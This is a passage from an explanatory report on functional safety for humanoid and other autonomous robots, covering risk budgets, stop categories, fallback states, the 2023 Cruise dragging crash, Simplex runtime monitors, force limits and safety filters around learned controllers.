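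So far the budget covers only deaths, as HSE's limits do. If 10% of hits cause a permanent injury (another invented figure), two falls a year would still give each worker a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an injury every year. A deployer who wants to hold the yearly risk of permanent injury to 1 in 100,000 as well can accept only one fall per million robot-hours, or one every five years in the whole warehouse. The limit must also cover battery fires and every other way the robots might harm a worker. A deployer who reserves half of it for these other hazards must also halve the rate of falls.

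### Failures per hour and failures per attempt

Prather and Keller object to this whole way of calculating. Failures per hour suit components such as relays and sensors, which wear out or break at random and at a fairly steady rate. Loss of balance depends on what the robot is doing and what is under its feet, and it can happen when nothing has failed. Camera misreadings also depend on the situation and can happen without a failure. A single hourly rate would therefore not accurately describe either an hour in a tidy aisle or an hour beside a busy packing bench.

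Their answer is to measure how often the robot succeeds at a particular task or recovers from a particular disturbance. This does not make the hourly budget useless, because the two measures are connected. If a robot meets situation *i* on average *n*ᵢ times an hour and falls with probability *q*ᵢ each time, its rate of falls is

*r* = *n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …

Suppose a robot falls once in every 1,000 times it steps on loose shrink-wrap. If it steps on shrink-wrap once in 100 hours, it falls once in 100,000 hours, which is the whole budget. Beside a packing bench, where it steps on shrink-wrap every hour, the same robot falls once in 1,000 hours. To stay within the budget there, it could fall only once in every 100,000 times it steps on shrink-wrap, or staff would have to keep the floor clear.

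Fleet averages can hide such a place. If one of the 50 robots works at that bench and the others fall once in 100,000 hours, the fleet has about three falls per 100,000 hours, only three times the budget. But the packer at the bench is close by for two falls a year and so has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, which is HSE's upper limit. The deployer should therefore work out the budget for the most exposed worker, not the average one.

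A safety function can also have a success rate. If a robot loses its balance once in 1,000 hours and a recovery routine prevents a fall 99 times out of 100, one uncontrolled fall per 100,000 hours remains. IEC 61508 already uses this kind of measure for functions that seldom have to act. But a robot that works 4,000 hours a year would need its recovery routine four times a year, which is frequent demand under the standard's definition, so the engineer has to go back to using failures per hour.

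Success rates mean little unless the test defines the disturbance. A robot might stay upright after nearly every gentle push but only half of the hard ones, so a manufacturer could improve its score by pushing more gently. Somebody also has to list the situations that go into the sum, and the list may omit a floor condition that nobody considers until a robot slips on it. Prather and Keller found no standard test method for balance as a safety function, so in 2025 a buyer could not yet compare two manufacturers' figures or prove that a robot met the budget.

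For now the deployer needs both an hourly error budget and success rates for each situation. The budget limits the errors a worker may face per hour across all situations, and the success rates show which situations produce them.

### The task budget

The calculation for task errors is simpler. Suppose, again with invented prices, that each of the example warehouse's 100,000 task errors a year costs $1.50 in staff time to fix and that one in 100 also destroys $40 worth of goods.

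| | At 0.5% errors | At 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff time | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Lost goods | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $190,000 | $38,000 |

An improvement that cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% saves $152,000 a year, so it is worth making only if it costs less than that. Eliminating the remaining errors would save at most another $38,000 a year, and the last errors are usually the most expensive to remove. At some point it becomes cheaper to pay people to pick up totes than to prevent more errors, so the best rate for ordinary task errors is seldom zero.

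The average cost of $1.90 per error applies only if all the goods are ordinary. The deployer should exclude goods such as insulin from the calculation and either set a separate limit for them or keep them away from the robots.

### Why injuries need a different calculation

A crushed hand should not be treated as just an expensive task error. Suppose a deployer expects one crushed hand a year, costing $100,000 in compensation and lost time, and could prevent it with a better gripper that costs $110,000 a year. By the reasoning of the task budget, the deployer should keep the old gripper and pay for the injury.

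The most obvious objection is that the wrong person bears the loss. A deployer whose robot drops a tote pays for the mistake and keeps whatever it saved by tolerating it, but if the robot crushes a worker's hand, the deployer still keeps the saving while the worker suffers the injury. HSE adds that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough activity could justify any danger to the people near it. Its framework therefore sets a limit that benefits cannot normally override.

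Below that limit, HSE lets the deployer consider costs, but the deployer still has to buy the gripper unless its price is grossly disproportionate to the loss it would prevent. Paying $110,000 to prevent a loss of $100,000 is not grossly disproportionate. Neither the courts nor HSE have set a ratio at which a cost becomes so. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE mentions that its nuclear inspectors start from costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they start from a factor of two where the risk is low and ten where it is high.

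Even a generous ratio can give an absurd result when the expected number of deaths is small. Suppose a worker stands beside every robot in the example warehouse at all times. Two uncontrolled falls a year would then cause one death in 1,000 years. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that price, preventing every fatal fall in the warehouse is worth £1,650 a year, or £16,500 with a factor of ten. A deployer who relied on this calculation alone could refuse almost any protection for 50 robots. With the pessimistic guesses about hits and deaths, the £1,650 becomes £33,000, so the answer depends mostly on two percentages that nobody knows. The task budget avoids this problem because a deployer with 100,000 errors a year can soon check the estimate.

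HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving out a precaution, and it does not allow one to justify falling below good practice. If good practice for a robot is a protective stop at PL d, the deployer has to provide the stop whatever the result of the analysis. The analysis can then help the deployer choose further measures, such as padding or wider aisles.

Although the two budgets need different rules, a change in one can affect the other. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would also reduce the number of times an error brings a worker within reach of a moving robot, from 100 a year to 20. If the improvement costs $170,000 a year, that is $18,000 more than it saves, and a deployer who looked only at the task budget would reject it. Under HSE's principles, the deployer would subtract those savings from the cost of the safety measure, then have to consider whether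 the remaining $18,000 a year is grossly disproportionate to the risk of sending someone within reach of a moving robot 80 more times.

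## Choosing the state a failing robot goes to

The two budgets limit how often the robots may fail. The deployer also has to decide what a robot does after something fails. Most machines should stop, but there are several ways to stop, and some robots can hurt people by stopping.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

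- **Category 0:** the machine cuts the power to its motors at once, and they coast or spring-loaded brakes hold them.
- **Category 1:** the machine slows down under power and cuts the power once it stands still.
- **Category 2:** the machine slows down under power and keeps the power on afterwards.

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts. It suits a machine that stops quickly by itself and is harmless without power, such as a small conveyor. It is also the right choice when the controller has gone wrong and may not slow the machine down properly. Category 1 suits a machine with a lot of momentum, such as a fast robot arm, which stays closer to its path if the motors slow it than if the brakes slam on. Category 2 suits short interruptions, since the robot can resume work immediately. But a motor that still has power can start by mistake, so a safety function has to check that the robot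 stays still and cut the power if it moves. The standard therefore allows only Category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop.

No category of stop frees a person the machine has already caught. If an arm has pinned a worker against a post, its brakes will keep her there after the power goes off. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move the arm without its motors.

### Why a two-legged robot cannot just switch off

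A robot arm bolted to the floor is normally safe once its joints are braked and its power is off. Prather and Keller, writing for an IEEE study group on humanoids, warn that a humanoid in the same condition may still fall over, and that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

A locked robot is in effect a statue, and it stands only while its centre of mass is above its feet. Suppose that a 70 kg robot in the example warehouse locks with its mass 12 centimetres behind its toes (an invented figure). A push from behind, 1.2 metres above the floor, tips it over if the force exceeds

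70 × 9.81 × 0.12 / 1.2 = 69 newtons,

which is about the weight of a 7 kg bag. A worker squeezing past could easily push that hard. If the robot locks with one foot in the air, it may need no push at all, and a robot without brakes in its legs simply crumples.

The robot therefore needs a ranked list of fallback states. It should take the highest one that is safe and still within reach. No standard prescribes such a list yet, but a reasonable one for the example warehouse would be:

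| Rank | Fallback state | Trigger | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow down or step aside | A person in the distance, or a weak radio signal | The robot can still trip |
| 2 | Stand still on both feet with the power on | A person nearby, or a lost connection | A hard shove, or a fault in the balance program |
| 3 | Sit or kneel, then cut the power | A person who stays close, a low battery, a failing sensor or motor, or the emergency stop | The robot may topple on the way down |
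| 4 | Fall in a chosen direction with the arms tucked in | The robot can no longer catch itself | 70 kg still hits the floor |
| 5 | Cut the power at once | The robot is already on the floor, or its program is moving it dangerously | An uncontrolled fall if it is still upright |

For the second state, Prather and Keller suggest a stance from which the robot would fall away from the person if it lost power. This works for one person but not for two on opposite sides. They also mention soft contact points, a low centre of mass, air bags and overhead gantries, all of which can help when the balance program has failed.

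The emergency stop belongs with the third state because it must end with the power off. A robot that can only stand and balance has no pose in which it can safely lose power.

### The fail-passive gap

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Machinery standards assume that a machine is safe without power, but a balancing robot is safe only while its program keeps working. To find out which part of a robot's protection nobody can certify, the team built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1. The robot carried small cubes between two points on a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell.

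The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. If somebody breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated industrial controller sends a stop signal over a safety-rated radio protocol. A program on the robot's computer receives the signal and commands the balance program to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot also stands still if the radio messages stop arriving. It is not allowed to move again until a person resets the system.

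For comparison, the team used a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop. Its sensing part has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, its controller 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.5. The total is about 7.4 per billion hours, well within performance level (PL) e. Engineers can rate the sensing and the controller of the humanoid's cell by the same method. But in place of the power switches, the cell has an ordinary computer with no safety rating and the manufacturer's balance program, whose failure rate nobody has established, so the chain as a whole has no performance level.

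The missing figure could easily outweigh all the others. If a robot had to stop once an hour and toppled in one of every 1,000 stops (both figures are invented), it would fall about once every 1,000 hours. Those falls would be more than 100,000 times as frequent as failures of the reference design, and a better light curtain would not prevent them.

The uncertified part also takes up most of the stopping time. Of the worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, the curtain, controller, radio and receiver together normally take at most 0.12 seconds. ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The curtain therefore has to be at least 1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 metres from the nearest point of danger, which is more than the width of the cell. The distance grows if the robot is walking towards the curtain.

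Ding and colleagues planned eight kinds of test, with 20 to 30 runs of each, but so far they have reported results only for the twelve runs with a lost connection. In those runs, the robot came to a standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They left a full study of stopping distance and reliability for later. They tentatively compare the stop to Category 1, but have not established whether or when the power goes off. If it stays on to keep the robot upright, the stop is Category 2, which the standard does not allow for an emergency stop.

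### Predicting whether a stop will work

A stopping routine that works while the robot is standing may fail while the robot is leaning over a conveyor. The safe-stoppable envelope of Sun and colleagues therefore contains only the states from which a fixed stopping routine succeeds with at least a chosen probability. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for a machine with 29 joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded a G1 robot as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They copied states from these recordings into a simulator and triggered the stopping routine from each one. A state counted as safe if the simulated robot reached its upright stance without an accident. Most states were easy to judge, so the team looked for those that the network misjudged most badly, took more samples around them and retrained the network. Each round added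 three new recordings.

In simulation, the final network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states and 94.3% of the safe ones. Sampling the same number of recordings evenly did slightly better, with 89.2% and 94.8%, but it needed 12,564 labelled states where the final network needed 7,339. The method therefore saves simulation time more than it improves accuracy. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones.

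Missing one unsafe state in 17 may be tolerable if the network detects the next one a moment later. False alarms in three safe states out of ten are a bigger problem, because a robot that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish a task. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected the network to the robot's decision to stop. They also found that it detected only 74.7% of unsafe states in simulations with a high-friction floor. A foot that cannot slide slightly during a sharp stop can tip the robot over, so a monitor trained on smooth concrete could miss more unsafe states on rubber matting in a warehouse.

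In most of the unsafe states in this task, the robot stood still without falling, but its arms hit something nearby as they moved to their default position. The stopping routine doesn't account for the robot's surroundings, so moving the arms more carefully might improve safety more than a better monitor would.

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2 because a strict threshold lets it detect over 99% of unsafe states. At that threshold, it recognises only 62% of safe ones. They also confuse the monitor's accuracy in simulation with the reliability of a complete safety function, which includes the sensors, the computer and the stop. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the monitor, expect it to reduce the risk but not to supply the evidence for certification.

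### How Digit stops

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the two-legged robot Digit, learned from experience that stopping can be dangerous. Its *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company once gave Digit an external safety controller, and that the robot fell over if communication with the controller failed. The controller was meant to protect people, but these falls could hurt them.

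The company then moved the safety controller onto the robot. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) lists Digit's safety equipment at the time: a controller for safety functions at PL d, an emergency stop button, a safety-rated protocol for messages between devices, and a Category 1 stop. According to heise online, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Agility Robotics also provides a hand-held control so that the customer's staff can intervene. The company still did not consider these measures enough to guarantee people's safety, so Digit 4 works behind physical barriers that keep it from falling on workers.

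Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. In a press release quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026), the company claims that the robot continuously looks for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the promotional video, it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Sitting is a sensible choice because a seated robot can't fall far, but the response depends on AI recognising the person in time.

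No service record supports the claim yet. Digit 5 will ship in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026). *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models had to stay behind barriers. It adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable than wheeled ones and more dangerous near people.

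Sitting down also takes time. Suppose a robot 1.8 metres tall needs 3 seconds to sit (an invented figure). A worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4.8 metres in that time. The robot has to start sitting when she is 4.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 metres away to finish before she is close enough for it to fall on her. If she appears from behind a rack 2 metres away, it doesn't have enough time. Sensors in the building could detect her earlier, and Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors.

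If each robot in the example warehouse had to sit ten times an hour for 30 seconds, it would lose a twelfth of its working time, and the warehouse would move about 1.7 million fewer totes a year. A manager would then be tempted to shorten the distance at which the robots react, so the deployer should treat that distance as part of the safety function and not let local staff change it.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

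The standard ISO 25785-1 should settle such questions. In its proposal for the project, ISO explained that no other standard fills the gap left by ISO 10218, because the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

ISO lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so the committee's experts are still commenting on it and a wider vote has to follow before publication. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

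The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or anything else. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part will cover fitting the robots into a particular site, so the first part, even when finished, will not specify how far apart a warehouse should keep robots and packers.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, write that China's industry ministry is consulting until 9 December 2026 on plans to write mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety. The plans do not yet set any requirements for manufacturers.

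### A robot holding a load

A robot with something in its hands can endanger people by dropping it, whether or not the robot itself stays upright. ISO guidance quoted by Prather and Keller asks designers to ensure "that loss of power does not lead to loss of load". A gripper that a spring holds shut meets this aim, but a simple suction cup does not, because it lets go soon after its pump stops. For the example warehouse, the fallback states could rank as follows:

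1. Put the load down where it belongs, then stop. The trigger is a low battery or any other fault that leaves the arms working.
2. Hold the load and stand still. The trigger is a person nearby or a brief loss of connection.
3. Lower the load to the nearest clear surface. The trigger is an overheating motor or a slipping grip.
4. Lock the arms and the gripper mechanically. The trigger is a power failure.
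5. Let go. The trigger is a hand caught in the gripper, or a fall that has become certain while nobody is under the load.

The fourth and fifth states conflict, because a gripper that never drops a tote will also keep hold of a trapped hand. Suppose two fingers hold a 15 kg tote by friction alone, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 (invented figures). Each finger must press with 15 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.5) = 147 newtons, which exceeds the 140-newton limit for a steady squeeze on a hand in the ISO guidance for robots that work alongside people. A better gripper hooks under the rim of the tote and carries the weight without squeezing.

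For a balancing robot, letting go of a load can also cause a fall. If the robot holds the same tote 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint of its feet, it has to lean back until its own centre of mass is 15 × 40 / 70 = 8.6 centimetres behind that midpoint. If its feet extend 12 centimetres behind the midpoint and its joints are locked when the tote drops, its centre of mass is only about 3 centimetres from the point where it would tip over backwards. The robot should therefore straighten up as it lets go, which it can do only with the power on.

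### A vehicle in a live lane

Stopping a failing car can be dangerous because another vehicle may hit it. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the vehicle can still achieve, so the same kind of stop may qualify on one road and be a poor choice on another. In a Level 3 car, a human driver must be ready to take over, but a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must reach the condition by itself.

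A robotaxi's options, from best to worst, are usually these:

1. Drive on slowly to a depot or car park. The trigger is a fault in a part that has a working backup, such as one of several cameras.
2. Pull over to the kerb or hard shoulder. The trigger is a fault that makes it unsafe to continue, while the car can still see the space it needs.
3. Slow down and stop in the lane with the hazard lights on. The trigger is the loss of the sensors it needs to change lanes, or the lack of anywhere to pull over.
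4. Brake hard in the lane. The trigger is an obstacle ahead or the failure of the main computer.

Even the third option requires fail-operational equipment. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and slowing by 3 metres per second every second takes 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. Its brakes, steering and some of its sensors have to keep working for that long after the fault. The stopped car may then block the street while it waits for remote staff.

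Pulling over normally protects everyone by clearing the lane, but after a collision it is dangerous if somebody is lying under the car.

### The Cruise crash, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Market Street in San Francisco against the signal, then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but struck her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

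It then began to pull over, dragging the woman trapped underneath about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to clear the lane. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them as a person. The car stopped for the second time only because the software detected an abnormal difference in wheel speeds.

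The brakes, steering and motor worked, and the car carried out its fallback much as intended. The mistake was to let it select that fallback without first locating the person. Staying put in a city street causes some delay and carries a small risk of another collision, but moving off with a person underneath can kill them. After hitting anything that might be a person, a car should stay where it is until a sensor or a human has confirmed that nobody is under or beside it. The choice is harder on a motorway, because a fast vehicle may run into the stopped car.

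Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still in such cases. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At a million miles a month, a fleet might have driven for 10 to 100 months before having one, so road testing alone could easily have missed the problem. An analyst could have found it without any driving by asking what would happen if the car pulled over with a person underneath.

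Cruise's dealings with the authorities made matters worse. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, declaring the cars unsafe for the public and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the first stop, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had failed to point out the dragging.

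Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later the company admitted filing a false report with the federal road safety regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### A drone in flight

A drone with rotors has to reach the ground before it can stop safely. Hovering only buys time, because it drains the battery. Its fallback states could rank as follows:

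1. Fly home or to a prepared landing site. The trigger is a lost radio link or a battery that is low but sufficient for the trip.
2. Hover briefly. The trigger is an obstacle, or a fault that may clear within seconds.
3. Land at the nearest clear spot. The trigger is a nearly empty battery, unreliable navigation or a failed motor.
4. Cut the motors and open a parachute. The trigger is a loss of control, or a drone that is about to leave its permitted area and ignores commands.

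The third option depends on how many rotors the drone has. A drone with eight rotors can usually land normally after losing one. A drone with four cannot keep its heading after losing one, but researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2014 that it can still stay up and descend under control if its software lets it spin.

A parachute softens a drone's impact, but the operator can no longer control where it lands. Suppose a 5 kg delivery drone fails at a height of 50 metres. Without a parachute, and ignoring air resistance, it falls for 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at 31 metres per second, with about 2,450 joules of energy. Under a parachute at 5 metres per second, it lands with about 63 joules. But the descent takes 10 seconds, during which a wind of 8 metres per second carries the drone 80 metres, perhaps from an empty field onto a road. Close to the ground, the parachute may not have time to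 open. The operator therefore has to plan a route with enough height for the parachute to open and enough empty ground on either side.

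## Building safety functions around a learned controller

A fallback state protects people only if the robot enters it in time. The learned controller is a poor choice for triggering the fallback, because when it creates a danger by misreading its surroundings, the same error keeps it from detecting that danger. For example, a controller that mistakes a crouching worker for a stack of bins will not detect that a person is at risk. Testing before deployment helps, but as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it cannot guarantee that the robot will meet only the situations its makers expected. Engineers therefore use a separate, simpler program to check the robot while it runs and decide when to trigger the fallback.

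### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this arrangement under the name Simplex. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it using a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any. A short program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

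Robots are harder to check, since often nobody can say whether a particular movement is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state that the movement would lead to. On a robot, the cycle runs many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a movement, such as a step towards a tote.
2. The checking program predicts where the movement would leave the robot and compares the result with fixed limits on speed, lean and distance from people.
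3. If the result is within the limits, the motors carry out the movement.
4. If it is not, a simple, verified fallback controller takes over and, for example, brings the robot to a standstill.
5. The learned controller gets the robot back once the robot is well inside the limits, or after a person has confirmed that it may continue. If it got control back right at the limit, the two controllers could alternate rapidly and make the robot unstable.

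The limits must lie inside the fallback controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is sure to bring the machine back to rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight-control program and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The elaborate program should keep the aircraft in states that the simpler one could handle.

Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex program cannot corrupt the simple parts, that the simple parts run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the design allows for. Two-legged robots do not yet meet the last condition, because their fallback relies on a balance program of unknown reliability. A deployer can therefore use a Simplex design for the robot's choice of where to walk and what to grasp, but not yet for its balance.

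### A rover that checks itself

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built the design into a small wheeled rover (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). They divided one chip into two isolated partitions that work like separate computers. One has a camera and an internet connection, and runs the neural network that steers the rover. The other has no internet access, reads a lidar (a laser distance sensor) and controls the motors.

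Every 100 milliseconds, the second partition checks the distance to the nearest obstacles. In open space it passes on the network's commands unchanged. As the rover nears an obstacle, the partition limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and in the innermost zone it stops the rover until a person resets it. When the team threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop command followed within one cycle. They also let a simulated attacker double the network's top speed. The rover began to weave, but the speed limits took effect near the walls and the rover finished the course.

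The team kept the side zones small as a compromise, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. Operators of warehouses with narrow aisles will be tempted to do the same.

A timer also limits how long the rover waits for the network's output. Most safety-related computers have such a watchdog timer, which triggers the fallback unless the program resets it before a deadline. It detects a program that has frozen or slowed down, but not one that promptly sends wrong commands. The deadline also needs some slack. When the team balanced a pendulum in a second experiment, each control cycle lasted 4 milliseconds and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98. That left a margin of only 0.02 milliseconds, and 10,000 cycles amount to only 40 seconds of balancing.

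### When both channels fail together

Designers often duplicate the parts that a safety function depends on. If two sensors disagree, the robot stops. This works well when parts break independently, but a common-cause failure disables both sensors at once.

Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 (all figures here are invented). If their misses are independent, both overlook the same person once in a million times. But if one miss in 20 comes from something that affects both, such as glare, this happens once in 20,000 times, which is 50 times as often. Adding a third detector of the same kind would hardly reduce that rate.

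The rover has this weakness. Its neural network and checking program both get their distances from the same lidar, so neither can detect a glass door if the laser passes through it. Shared software can also cause redundant systems to fail together. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its main and backup guidance computers within a tenth of a second because both ran the same program and failed on the same number. In nuclear power, according to *GURU* (2026), software faults present in every identical copy are the main common-cause concern, and the established defence is to use different designs.

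*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for systems with learned components. Different designs can still share a weakness. Two neural networks from different suppliers may both miss a kneeling person because they were trained on the same photographs, none of which showed anyone kneeling. Two independent programs may receive the same wrong map in the same update. The example warehouse should therefore never update a robot's controller and its safety functions at the same time, and should try each update on a few robots before installing it on all 50.

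### How hard a robot may touch a person

Near people, one option is to make contact harmless. The ISO guidance for robots that work alongside people, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force on each part of the body to roughly the level at which pain begins. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a steady squeeze and 280 for a brief impact. The guidance treats the body as a spring, so the highest permissible speed of impact is

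*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Here *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the moving masses of the person and the robot. For the chest, the guidance assumes a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If a 70 kg robot from the example warehouse walks into somebody, *μ* is 25.5 kg and the highest allowed speed is 0.35 metres per second. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the force would be about 800 newtons, nearly three times the limit. A robot falling at 3 metres per second would hit with more than eight times the limit.

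Padding lowers these forces by softening the contact, but force limits still suit a gripper or a light arm better than the whole body of a walking robot. If the person cannot recoil, for example because there is a rack behind her, the lower limit for squeezing applies.

### How far away a robot must stop

A robot that is too heavy or fast for the force limits has to stop before it reaches anyone. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot constantly measures the distance to the nearest person and slows down or stops as the gap shrinks. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* describes a commercial system that lets a robot run at full speed when the area is clear, slows it as a person approaches and stops it if they come too close.

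Suppose that a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot walks towards her at 1.0. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows evenly to a standstill over 0.8 seconds (invented figures). Before it has stopped, the gap between them shrinks by

1.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) + 1.0 × 0.2 + ½ × 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.2 metres.

This distance is enough for a robot that stays upright. A robot 1.6 metres tall that may topple as it stops can hit someone another 1.6 metres away, so it needs 3.8 metres of clearance.

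The designer then has to add margins for measurement errors, outstretched arms and the time between measurements. *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026) describes a warehouse robot that drives at up to 2 metres per second among people and has a lidar that scans 30 times a second. Between two scans, the robot and a person walking towards it can get 12 centimetres closer to each other.

The worker's walking accounts for 1.6 metres of the 2.2-metre separation distance, so the robot's stopping time matters more than its speed. Every extra tenth of a second before the robot starts to brake adds 26 centimetres. Slowing to 0.3 metres per second in advance would cut the distance to 0.8 metres if the robot could brake just as hard. A two-legged robot that has to finish its step would save less, and because it is 1.6 metres tall, it could still hit someone standing more than 0.8 metres away if it fell.

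A packer who takes a tote from a robot's hands is always inside the 3.8 metres, so this method cannot protect her. In the example warehouse, the robots could instead put the totes on a conveyor that carries them to packers at a safe distance.

### Safety filters

Switching to a fallback controller can be abrupt. A safety filter instead changes the learned controller's command only as much as it has to. One kind uses a barrier function *h*, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter replaces a risky command with the nearest one that satisfies

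d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and so never crosses it.

For example, a robot walking towards a wall has to stay at least 0.5 metres away from it. If *d* is the distance in metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.5. With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may walk at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall, and at up to 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. If the obstacle is instead a worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster when they are 2 metres apart, and at 1.1 or faster when they are 1 metre apart. If a rack blocks its way back, no command satisfies the rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

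Other filters use reachability analysis to find every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid a collision, then keep the robot out of those states. Nesti and colleagues warn that such methods need a lot of computation and work poorly on complex machines. If each variable can take 100 values, a model with two variables has 10,000 states and one with six has a trillion. A Unitree G1 has 29 joints, each with a position and a speed, so engineers have to use a much simpler model.

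Both kinds of filter rely on proofs about a model of the robot. Those proofs apply to the real robot only if the model's errors stay within known bounds, the motors can deliver what the filter commands, the computer finishes in time, and the sensors locate everything correctly. If the camera software fails to detect a worker, for example, the filter will calculate a speed that would be safe if the aisle were empty.

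Neither filters nor Simplex designs are clearly better. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that filters can make the commands oscillate. A Simplex design confines the learned controller to states from which the fallback has been proved to work, which may be only some of the states from which it does work. To give the learned controller more freedom, the researchers equip a mobile robot with several verified fallback controllers and switch between them. This kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and choosing a controller took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control cycle.

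### Should AI carry a safety function?

All these protections depend on detecting where people are. A conventional safety scanner measures distances reliably, but it cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet. A camera with a neural network often can, though nobody can predict all its mistakes. Companies therefore disagree about whether AI should be part of the safety function.

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, by the chief legal and safety officer of the warehouse robot maker Vecna Robotics, argues that robots can use AI for navigation but need a separate safety layer with "defined, verifiable logic" to stop them. According to the article, an AI-based layer offers no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation.

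One of the article's examples shows that verifiable logic has gaps too. In 2018, a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to the article, the robot did exactly what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

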